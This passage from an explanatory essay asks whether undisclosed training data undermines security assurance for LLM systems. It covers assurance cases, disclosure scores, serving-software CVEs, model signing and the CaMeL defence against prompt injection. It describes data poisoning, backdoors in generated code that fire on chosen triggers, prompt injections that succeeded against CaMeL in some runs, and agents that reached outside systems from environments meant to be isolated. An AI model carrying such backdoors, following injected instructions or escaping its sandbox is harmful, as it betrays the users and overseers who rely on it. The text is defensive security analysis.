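# Does hidden training data undermine security assurance for large language model systems?

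## What has to be assured, and what is hidden?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from training data, a collection of text far too large for any person to read. Companies build these models into chat assistants, search tools and programs that write code, and most do not disclose the training data of their widely used models. People disagree about whether this secrecy matters for security. Some hold that a product built on a language model is software, so buyers can assess it with the methods they already use for other software. Others argue that the data shapes how the model behaves, so a developer who hides the data hides part of what a buyer has to assess.

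The dispute is about assurance. The most useful of the definitions in *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. Security assurance is therefore justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated security claims. It applies to particular claims about a system, not to the system in general. Trusting a supplier because of its name is not assurance, since that trust doesn't rest on evidence about the claims.

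The usual way to set out the grounds is an assurance case, a structured argument that links each security claim to the evidence for it. NIST's *assurance case* takes its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026 and lists four parts: a top-level claim, a systematic argument, evidence, and explicit assumptions. Suppose a supplier claims that no customer can read another customer's files. It breaks this into smaller claims, for instance that the service encrypts each customer's files with a separate key and that only two administrators can access the keys. It supports each smaller claim with evidence, perhaps a configuration record or a report from a team hired to try to break in. It also states its assumptions, such as that the company running the data centre is honest. A sceptical reader can then challenge any of the claims, evidence or assumptions, or the reasoning that connects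 them.

ISO/IEC 15026-2 prescribes the structure of an assurance case but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents, so a supplier can fully comply with weak evidence. The scope of ISO/IEC 15026-1 also excludes assurance for services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, which is how most buyers use a language model.

### A coding assistant for a public agency

Take a public agency that wants to buy a coding assistant. The assistant will suggest and edit code for the agency's programmers. The supplier, which also developed the model, runs it on its own machines, and the agency reaches it over an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another and receives answers. Before it signs, the agency wants assurance of five claims:

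1. The software has no known exploitable flaw.
2. Customer data stays separate, so that no other customer can read the agency's code or requests.
3. The model that the supplier serves is the model that somebody tested.
4. The model has no backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only under a condition of the attacker's choosing.
5. The model does not reveal secrets from its training data.

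Each of these claims has failed, either in practice or in a laboratory. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models that companies offer as services, and it includes a case for each claim. A scan of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts, all of which ran hidden code when loaded. An audit of 17 commercial API providers in late 2024 found seven that shared a cache (a store of recent work that speeds up similar requests) across users. A stranger can use such a cache to check guesses about what someone else has asked by timing the answers. Another audit, from mid-2024, compared 31 access points to Meta's Llama models with the original weights Meta released, and 11 of them gave measurably different output. This doesn't necessarily indicate fraud, since a provider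 that compresses a model to save money can produce the same difference.

The review's evidence on backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models and found that they survived standard safety training. On secrets, one attack made ChatGPT emit pieces of its training data at about 150 times the normal rate.

A flaw in the software, a leak between customers and a swapped model are faults of code or operation. A memorised secret enters the model through training, and a backdoor usually does too. The agency cannot treat training as someone else's responsibility, at least under the definition in NIST's *System Assurance*, which covers exploitable vulnerabilities designed or inserted into the system, on purpose or by accident, at any time in its life cycle.

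### The parts of the system

The agency buys an LLM system, which is a language model together with the software, tools, data stores and settings through which people use it. For assurance purposes, its parts are application code, serving software, weights and training data.

The application code, the part closest to the programmer, includes the code editor plug-in and the logic that assembles each request from standing instructions, the programmer's question and project files. It may also let the model trigger tools, for example to run a test. The serving software runs on the supplier's machines. It checks who is calling, groups requests from different customers to keep the expensive chips busy, maintains the caches, and counts usage for billing. Both are ordinary programs, even if they do unusual work.

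A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its outputs. They are software only in a loose sense. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with source code, which programmers write so that other people can read and edit it. An expert cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

The training data differs from the other components. The assistant doesn't use it when answering a programmer's question, and the supplier never ships it. Its effect is already in the weights. This can support both sides of the dispute, because the data is not part of the running product, but the weights that determine the answers were produced from it.

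Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web and existing datasets, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This gives the model its general command of language and code. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant using smaller and more carefully chosen material: examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks in which the model is rewarded for success. Zingg and colleagues also list a middle stage that uses specialised material such as code, mathematics or very long documents.

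A model's training data therefore consists of several collections, and a developer can publish one while withholding another. According to Zingg and colleagues, the British firm Locai Labs released all of its own post-training data for its Jupiter model, but only part of the pretraining data for the Nvidia model it built on is public.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the provider of a public API controls the model, the serving software and the interface, but exposes only the interface. The agency or its contractor controls the application code. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. A customer who buys through a reseller must also rely on the reseller's word about which model is answering.

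### Unpublished, undocumented, unexamined

"Hidden" training data can mean three things. Data is unpublished when the developer has it, and may know it well, but outsiders cannot obtain it. It is undocumented when nobody has kept a proper record of where it came from and what was done to it. It is unexamined when the developer itself has never fully looked at what it collected.

In practice, a developer can document data without publishing it. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five summaries they could find. Four passed, with top marks for the Swiss model Apertus, and the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had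 published none by March 2026.

Publishing training data does not guarantee good records either. Some developers release a list of web links instead of the text itself, and Zingg and colleagues note that the linked material can change or disappear, as the books in the public RedPajama dataset did.

Unexamined data is the most awkward case because the developer cannot solve the problem by disclosing more. Zingg and colleagues argue that the training data of leading models is too large for anyone to inspect, by hand or with automated tools, in the depth needed to find vulnerabilities. That includes the developer, which can filter and sample its own data. If they are right, an agency that obtained the full collection would receive something the developer had never read in full. Text written by other models adds to the problem. Developers now use a good deal of it in post-training, and a model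 trained on it can pick up traits of the model that wrote it without anyone intending this.

The best measure of what developers disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Five indicators concern the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would let an outsider replicate it. On average, the companies earned 15% of these points. Eight of the 13 earned none, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IBM earned all five, and without it the average drops to about 8%.

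Companies did somewhat better, at 31%, on a separate set of 12 indicators about how they acquired their data. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 92% on those indicators and zero on the properties of the data. A company can therefore explain where its data comes from and still leave outsiders unable to tell how much there is or what it contains.

The average total score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures should be compared with care because Wan and colleagues added 55 new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The low marks for data do not depend on that comparison, and data was also a weak spot in both earlier editions. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's perfect score on data is evidence that IBM describes its data well, but not that the data is clean.

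### Levels of openness and of access

Developers can publish the weights, the data, the training code and its documentation, or any combination of these. The table follows the classification by Zingg and colleagues and uses their examples as of October 2026.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None of the three | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova |
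| Open-weight | Weights | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open-weight with training code | Weights and training code | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open-weight with data | Weights and most or all training data | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Fully open | Weights, training code and most or all training data | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

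Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with published data and closed weights. In the bottom row, "most or all" includes some incomplete releases. Nvidia withholds data that it has no right to redistribute, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's data is not public.

Many models that people call open belong in the second row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish weights, but in the transparency index they disclosed only the size of their training data and none of the other four properties. The agency's coding assistant belongs in the top row, as do many other models. API release was the most common form among the notable 2025 models that Stanford's AI Index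 tracked, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

Openness describes what a developer gives to everybody, while access describes what a particular party can do. With black-box access, a party can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Some APIs also return the probability that the model assigned to each fragment of its answer, or let customers train the model further on their own examples. With white-box access, a party can examine and run the weights and see the model's internal activity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. The developer of a closed model can also grant it privately, say to a government evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement, while the agency that buys the product has only black-box access. Neither kind of access includes the training data, which the developer would have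 to provide separately.

### Who might cause the harm

The claim that a model has no backdoor is hard to assess without specifying who might have planted one. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries.

A hostile user attacks only through what the model reads while it is in use. The term covers both a person who coaxes the assistant into giving forbidden help and an attacker who never uses the product but hides instructions in a web page or code file that the assistant later processes.

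Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. An outside poisoner has no access to the developer's systems, so they post the material on public sites and hope a developer collects it, without knowing whether or when that will happen. Some act more directly by circulating a doctored copy of published weights under the original name.

An insider works for the developer and can access parts of the data, training code or weights, but has to get past colleagues, code review and audits. In an example from Zingg and colleagues that closely fits the agency's situation, an engineer secretly adds training examples that make the model more likely to write insecure code.

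Finally, the developer itself may be the adversary. Because it controls everything about the assistant, it could build one that passes every audit but secretly sends customers' data back to the developer.

Zhou and colleagues divide the field more finely and add some parties that matter to the agency, such as a fellow customer who spies on a shared cache and a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model. They also observe that most researchers who focus on the model assume the provider can be trusted.

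What counts as evidence depends on the adversary. A signed record that the developer's staff reviewed the training data gives the agency some assurance against an outsider who poisons the data, and perhaps against an insider. It gives no assurance against a dishonest developer, because the developer wrote it. An agency that has a strong contract with a long-standing developer may reasonably leave developer dishonesty out of its assurance case. The ISO/IEC definition then requires the agency to state the developer's honesty as an assumption, where everyone who relies on the case can see it.

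## How much of the system can be assessed like other software?

Most of the coding assistant that the agency wants to buy is ordinary code, and security assessors have decades of practice with ordinary code. The case for doing without the training data starts there. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. An LLM system is a software system.
2. Assessors can reach justified confidence in a software product without seeing everything that went into it. Buyers rely on this whenever they accept a closed-source product after tests, audits and limits on what it may do.
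3. A model cannot harm anyone just by calculating. Harm follows only when a tool, another program or a person acts on the output.
4. Assessors can examine and restrict the tools and programs around a model without knowing what the model learned from.
5. A buyer can therefore have security assurance for an LLM system whose training data is hidden.

An assessor who doesn't understand the model can still treat it as an unreliable part whose failures the rest of the system has to handle. Engineers take the same approach when they build dependable storage from disks that they expect to fail.

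### CISA's two posts

The first premise has official support in the United States, from two blog posts by staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Lai and Spring's August 2023 post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, calls AI "a type of software system" and asks developers to apply existing security practice at every stage, from design to retirement. It says that programs that read model files should guard against code hidden in them, and that AI flaws should receive identifiers in the style of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software flaws. It also asks developers to list models and their "dependencies, including data" in a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts.

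In the November 2024 post, *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming, by which they mean third-party safety and security evaluation, as part of the established framework of software testing, evaluation, verification and validation. They accept that tools and technical details differ for AI, but see no difference "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". CISA lists both posts among its key AI publications, but blog posts are not binding.

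Neither post claims that hidden data is harmless. Lai and Spring write that managing data for AI differs in important ways from managing it for other software, and that some AI-specific assurance problems will remain after developers have done the standard engineering. They also reason that, because attackers can extract training data from models, a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to that data. A buyer can follow this policy only if it knows how sensitive the data was.

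Lai and Spring's stronger claim is that AI-specific problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Attackers already know how to exploit unpatched flaws in conventional software, and someone who takes over the server can change the model's answers without any special knowledge of AI. Securing the rest first is good advice against an attacker looking for the easiest way in, but it helps less against someone who poisons the training data, because they never need to touch the server.

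### Three parallels with older software

Spring and Bawa answer three common reasons for thinking that AI needs its own kind of testing.

Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25 in reply to the claim that AI is different because it can endanger lives. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code. The case shows that safety has long belonged in software testing, but it doesn't show that assessors of AI can obtain the same evidence. Although hard to find, the Therac-25's flaw was in code that somebody could read and correct.

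Models are harder to assess than conventional software. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) treat models as programs in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, which describes how Google protects its own AI development. But they add that experts can often work out what a conventional program does by taking it apart, whereas they can understand a model only partially, by observing its behaviour on a small fraction of possible inputs.

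The second parallel concerns reliability. Automated braking software has to cope with slippery roads, unexpected pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely. Its designers estimate how likely such events are, choose a safety margin and test whether the system matches their assumptions. Spring and Bawa argue that evaluators of AI face the same task. The parallel holds well where the assistant has a clear job and the hazards arise by chance. It is weaker when an adversary picks the hazard, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a condition that the testers left out, and ordinary test results then provide little evidence about the backdoor.

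Their third and boldest parallel is that all software is fundamentally probabilistic. They cite Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, and CVE-2021-23017, a flaw in the NGINX web server that could let an attacker take control of a machine by changing one or a few bytes of input. They are right that conventional software can behave unpredictably, but Rice's theorem supports less than they need. It rules out a procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, and they do. Lai and Spring themselves recommend memory-safe languages, whose compilers reject many programs so that those they accept are free of certain errors. Developers of large language models have no similar way to rule out a backdoor.

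The reply also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Spring and Bawa report the worry that small changes in an AI system's training data may change its outputs entirely. Their examples of unpredictable software concern changes in input, timing and deliberate randomness, but none concerns a change in the material used to make the program. The parallels therefore support the first premise, that assessors should start from software methods, but give little support to the conclusion that assessors can ignore the data.

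### From "AI is software" to "the data does not matter"

Kimchi, a vendor that runs open-weight models for customers, argues that security risk depends mainly on where a model runs and where the data is stored, rather than where the model was trained. It cites a leak of chat histories from DeepSeek's hosted service. People who ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines had no records in the exposed database. Kimchi has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a good one about the confidentiality of users' requests. It doesn't apply to backdoors, because a backdoor is part of the weights and is therefore present on any machine that runs them.

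Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* makes a similar argument with less at stake commercially. It quotes Jason Martin, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, who sees "nothing intrinsic in the weights" that will compromise the user. He argues that a model on the customer's own machine will not send data to China by itself. He is right that weights alone cannot open a network connection, but an assistant with tools can open one if the model generates the request and the surrounding software executes it. HiddenLayer's analysis of DeepSeek-R1 found no country-specific backdoors, which is some evidence about that model but not about others.

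*LLM and LLM system risks and safeguards*, from the software company Red Hat, sets out the reasoning in the most detail. It describes a model as having a small attack surface, because attackers can reach it only through its input. It advises assessors to concentrate on the LLM system as a whole and to treat all model output as untrusted. This approach could work even with quite a bad model. However, the paper does not mention hidden training data, so readers who conclude from its advice that the data does not matter are making that inference themselves.

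Assessing the whole system is preferable in any case. Lucas points out in *FAFO* that measurements of a model alone provide no assurance about the product people use, because each of the other components can reduce or increase the risk. Full knowledge of the training data would have the same limitation. Even if the agency read every document used to train its coding assistant, an insecure plug-in could still leak the agency's code.

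The software analogy itself provides the strongest reply to the conclusion that a system can be assessed without its training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare training to a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. They count the datasets among the sources and dependencies, along with the training framework and the code that defines the model. A buyer who accepts this comparison will include training data among the things to assess, as Lai and Spring do.

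Programmers at a company that keeps its source code private have at least written that code, and have often reviewed each change. A model's developer may never have examined its training data in full, so the fact that buyers accept closed-source programs is only a partial defense of hidden training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues also list practices that software teams take for granted and model developers often lack: mature version control for datasets, fully scripted builds, and builds that give the same result when repeated.

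Governments have not settled the question either. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code by stating that AI "has distinct differences to software", including data poisoning. But this voluntary code is an addendum to the UK's software code, and much of it covers familiar duties such as keeping inventories and planning for incidents.

NIST also identifies both similarities and differences between securing AI and securing other software. In *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) presented a project that adapts the US government's existing catalogue of security controls to AI, and said the controls would be largely similar to those for any software. The project's concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes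 risks "distinct from traditional software", including the security of training data.

In their illustration for a poisoned model, Pillitteri and Vassilev suggest familiar controls: least privilege, change control, separation of systems, monitoring, integrity checks, input validation and supply-chain controls. Most of these make it harder to tamper with a model or limit the damage afterwards. Input validation and supply-chain controls could extend to the training data, but only the developer can apply them there. They describe the example as notional, and the guidance is still in development, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (the project's new name).

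### What an assessor can check without the data

The ordinary methods work well for the agency's first two claims, that the software has no known exploitable flaw and that customers' data stays separate. Reviewers can read the application code to see how it builds requests, which files it includes and how it handles the answers. The agency can arrange that review itself, but a review of the serving software needs the supplier's staff or an outside auditor whom the supplier lets in.

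Dependency checks look for known flaws in components that programmers didn't write themselves. An assessor lists each component with its version and compares the list with public records such as the CVE catalogue. Some components can be hard to find. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java component that sat as many as twelve layers down in some products, so a team could depend on the component without knowing. The same method works for the libraries that run a model, but not for what the model learned. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) notes that traditional software inventories fail to capture data poisoning and manipulation of the model.

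Some security checks do not depend on the training data. Penetration testers, for example, attack a running system with its owner's permission. They can try to log in as someone else, reach internal services or make one customer's files appear in another's session. The agency can test some of this with only two accounts. To look for a shared cache like those auditors found at seven commercial providers, a tester sends a long, unusual request from the first account, repeats it from the second and compares the response times over many trials. A consistently faster answer on the second account suggests that the accounts share a cache. The supplier can then produce the cache settings, which are stronger evidence than the timing alone.

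The results go out of date because a supplier can change a hosted service at any time. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) hold that AI needs both common and novel controls. They describe assurance at Google as continuing work, in which red teaming, vulnerability management, attack detection and response, and threat intelligence all inform repairs. For the agency, continuing assurance means asking for current patch records and repeat tests as well as a pre-sale report.

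*On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) recommends a report that traces thirty years of software security measurement, from outside penetration testing through code analysis to standards for how developers work. According to the report, a similar approach will probably work for AI but will not yield a "security meter". The agency should therefore expect its assessors to provide evidence for particular claims rather than an overall score.

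### Flaws in loading and serving software

Model files deserve attention because some can run code. Developers have often saved models with pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. A program that opens such a file may carry out those instructions before the model produces any text. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend safetensors instead, which stores the numbers without executable code. They also warn that some other common formats can run code, including PyTorch files that use pickle internally.

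Loading restrictions can fail. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and running models, has a "weights only" setting that is meant to keep a file from doing anything except supplying numbers. According to the record for CVE-2025-32434, a malicious file could still run an attacker's code with this setting on, in every version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Teams that had followed the advice to use the setting were exposed until they updated, and an assessor could detect this by checking the version number.

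Software for serving models has had similar problems. vLLM, which many organisations use to run models for large numbers of users, could exchange data between machines through an add-on called Mooncake. It packed that data with pickle and sent it over unprotected network connections, so anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-32444, affected only installations that used Mooncake, in versions from 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5.

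A later vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164, was in the interface that customers use. Besides text, the interface accepted requests that customers had already converted to arrays of numbers. It didn't check those arrays carefully enough when loading them, so a malformed one could make the program write outside its reserved memory. That could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1 fixed it. In a shared service, the attacker could have been another customer, and the agency's claim about separation would have failed however good the model was.

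These cases are the best evidence for the software view. Each flaw has an identifier, a range of affected versions and a fix, and a supplier can show that it has installed the fix. An agency that spent all its effort on the training data would miss these flaws. But the flaws are in code that people can read, so the success of these methods here is no reason to expect them to work as well on the weights.

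### Signing and admission checks

The third claim, that the supplier serves the same model somebody tested, requires evidence of the model's identity. A developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the model file, and sign it with a private cryptographic key. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, describes an experiment with signed models on Kaggle, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Users could confirm that a model came from its stated author and that nobody had tampered with it on the way. A signature is not evidence that the author trained the model well or honestly.

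Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an admission gate that uses signatures. The gate is an automatic check that a model must pass before anyone can train it further or deploy it. The developer supplies two sets of claims. Training claims record the datasets, code, software environment and main settings used to train the model. Release claims record its file format, any included code, scan results and the permissions it needs. A signature ties the claims to the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach them to a different model without detection.

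The gate first checks the format and refuses unsafe ways of loading the file. It verifies any signatures and records present, then scans the accompanying packages and scripts. It can also use signals, such as an unexpected attempt to reach the internet, from tools that monitor the model as it loads in an isolated environment. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

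Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model from a public site. The file has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate scans it, quarantines it and reports what is missing. A person can then ask for signed records or repackage the file in a safer format. If a trial load shows suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model. This is sensible engineering, but theirs is a position paper with no experimental results, and it is still unknown how often such a gate would block harmless models.

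The paper acknowledges that static checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. The training claims have a related weakness, because a signed list of datasets doesn't show that the list is accurate or that anyone examined the data. It does tie a definite statement by the developer to a particular file, which helps investigators if someone later finds poisoned data in one of those datasets.

For the coding assistant, the supplier would have to run the gate, because the agency never receives the weights. The UK code calls for developers to publish hashes for model components they make available to others, but an API customer has no file to compare with the hash. The agency can obtain a signed statement that the supplier's servers loaded the tested file, which supports the third claim as long as the supplier is honest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*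 (2026) also calls for protecting data integrity during collection, processing and training, all of which take place on the developer's side.

### Designing for a model that may be bad

These checks cannot exclude a backdoor, so the software view depends heavily on its third and fourth premises, which are about limiting what the model can do. CyberArk's *AI Treason* recommends that designers "assume breach", which means building the system as though the model will act in an attacker's interest. Assessors can then work on several questions they can answer about the model's surroundings, instead of trying to settle whether the model has a backdoor.

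Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. The coding assistant needs the files for the current task, but not the passwords for the agency's live systems or the right to publish code. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* goes further and proposes changing the permissions based on what the model has read. For example, an assistant might be able to edit files at the start of a session but lose that ability after it opens a web page that a stranger could have written.

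Isolation puts the assistant's tools in a sandbox, an environment with no access to other machines except through approved connections. If the model calls a tool to send source code to an unknown address, the connection fails. But a hosted assistant needs an open connection to its supplier, and every request carries some of the agency's code, so a sandbox at the agency doesn't protect that code from a dishonest supplier. To close that route, the agency would have to run the model on machines it controls. Even then, AI Security Ops' *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?* advises against treating a model as safe because it runs locally, and recommends a workflow in which the model is never a single point of trust.

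Isolation depends on people configuring it correctly, and they have sometimes failed to do so. In several AI evaluations in 2026, agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had meant to isolate.

Requiring approval lets a person stop a model's proposed action before it takes effect. This works when the person can tell from the proposal what will happen. A programmer asked to approve "delete the release branch" can understand the request and refuse it. A request to approve four hundred changed lines tells the programmer much less, and after fifty harmless requests they may stop reading closely. Approval is therefore better reserved for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy to understand.

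### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Permissions control which actions a system may take. Information-flow control also tracks where data comes from and limits where it may go. The most developed example for language models is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that leads a model to follow instructions its user never gave.

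According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the design, CaMeL builds on a pattern from the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but cannot call tools. An interpreter written in conventional code runs the program and makes the tool calls.

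Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to summarise a bug report and send the summary to a colleague named Dana. The planning model writes a plan with three steps: fetch the report, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to Dana. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the report to send the project's passwords to another address. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model into producing a strange summary, but that model cannot add a step to the plan or replace Dana as the recipient, because the plan and the recipient both came from the programmer's request.

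Even with this division, an attacker can still corrupt the data that a correct step uses. If the programmer had asked the assistant to send the summary to "whoever filed the report", the address would come from the report. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to every value to record its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call, its arguments and their labels against a policy, which allows or denies the call. A policy could forbid sending restricted files to an address taken from an untrusted document.

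This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for tool-using assistants, with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a larger loss in new runs of CaMeL, where the policies blocked every attack but the share of useful work collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one category of tests on a model called MiMo-v2.5. The same paper reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) makes the plausible prediction that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

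The new runs also showed a weakness in the division between the two models. One task told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, and two attacks succeeded in runs without policies. The planner, which was not malicious, did what the user asked and so gave whoever wrote the file control over the assistant's actions.

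CaMeL is designed to protect a sound planner from hostile data, and only some of its guarantees hold if the planner itself has a backdoor. The planning model does not read files or web pages, so a stranger cannot set off the backdoor by posting its trigger there. The trigger has to appear in the user's own request. An attacker could still choose a trigger that users might include in their requests, such as the name of a particular agency or programming library.

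The interpreter is separate code, so it will still deny any call that breaks a policy, even if the planner is compromised. If a file's label lists its permitted readers, a plan to send that file to an outsider should fail. But the user can no longer be sure that the plan reflects the request, and a compromised planner can take any action the policies allow. It can also write a harmful value directly into the plan, and the interpreter will have no untrusted source to record for that value. The remaining protection is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool.

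If the quarantined model also has a backdoor, which is likely when both roles run on the same weights, its text may be harmful too, though the policies can limit where that text goes. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) notes that CaMeL's designers acknowledge that information can still leak indirectly through some side channels, such as timing or the number of requests.

### Harm in the output itself

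Tracking where information comes from does not show whether it is correct. In one of the two attacks that succeeded in the original tests of CaMeL, the user asked the assistant to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had written. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that this kind of case remained unsolved in four independent systems, and suggests that it is a limit of information-flow defences in general rather than a fault in any one design.

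This limit applies to a coding assistant's everyday work. The agency wants the assistant's code to leave the sandbox and enter a live system. Least privilege, isolation and information-flow rules will all let the code through, because the user requested it.

Generated code can still be assessed like other software. Red Hat recommends treating it as untrusted, running it in a sandbox and checking it with automatic analysis tools. Agencies already do much of this with code from contractors, whose education and motives they cannot inspect either. Review and testing catch many mistakes whatever their cause, and a tool that recognises a flaw can find it as easily in a model's code as in a person's.

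The comparison with contractors is weaker for deliberate flaws. Analysis tools are good at detecting known patterns, such as a database query that includes unchecked input. They are worse at detecting that a program grants access to the wrong people, because that depends on rules outside the code. A dishonest contractor affects a few clients, but one model may write code for thousands of organisations, so a single planted tendency can put the same weakness in all of them. Red Hat itself says that nobody can reduce the probability of flawed code to zero.

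The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that more companies than people realise cannot use Chinese open-weight models, even on their own machines. Commenting on Lambert's post, Willison (2025) calls the closed training data "the root problem", because nobody can conclusively rule out that such a model would add backdoors to the code it generates. Running the model locally keeps requests away from its developer but does not address this concern.

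Suppose the assistant omits one condition from an access check, but only in projects that mention the agency by name. The code does nothing forbidden in the sandbox and passes the programmers' tests. A reviewer who spots the omission will probably take it for an ordinary mistake and correct the file. The agency still won't know whether the model made a mistake or responded to a trigger, so it won't know whether to search everything else the assistant has written.

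## What can go wrong in data that the buyer cannot see?

A flaw in the assistant's code may come from the model's training, and the agency has no record of that training. The developer's training choices affect the agency's security, but the agency cannot examine or reverse them.

### Decisions the vendor makes for the buyer

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a Virginia think tank that studies machine learning security, made this argument in its January 2024 report, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. In an architectural risk analysis, engineers examine a system's design part by part to work out how each part could fail. The report describes 81 risks and ties 23 of them to the "black box", the part of a language model that the vendor builds and keeps closed.

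Gary McGraw, a software security veteran and co-founder of BIML, explained the black box in Decipher's *Q&A*. When BIML adapted its general model of machine learning to LLMs, four of the model's nine components fell inside the black box. In those components, the vendor decides which data to train on, how to divide it up and when training is finished, and a customer who buys or rents the result accepts those decisions. McGraw said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that companies such as Google and OpenAI make risk decisions "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are".

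In its assurance case, the agency can state the assumption that the developer filtered its data well. But the agency doesn't know what the developer removed or how, so nobody reading the case can judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

BIML derived the 23 risks from the design of language models and did not measure how often any of them leads to harm. The term "black box" also covers both vendors' secrecy about their decisions and the fact that nobody fully understands how a trained model works. According to TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw sees the risks in both open and closed models. When Rik Farrow suggested in an interview that labelling the data's origins wouldn't help, McGraw replied that it would give some idea of what the machine had become but would not explain how it works. Disclosure could therefore address only some of the 23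 risks.

In the same Dark Reading article, Daryan Dehghanpisheh of the security company Protect AI objected that attackers who want to trick a model or steal from it have easier routes, such as impersonating someone to deceive the target company's engineers. Lai and Spring's advice to secure the ordinary software first rests on similar reasoning. The strength of the objection depends on how hard poisoning is, which researchers have since partly measured.

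### How poisoned text becomes a backdoor

Data poisoning needs no break-in, because it works through the normal training process. At each step of pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the fragment of text, or token, that really follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. For a text of *n* tokens, the algorithm tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

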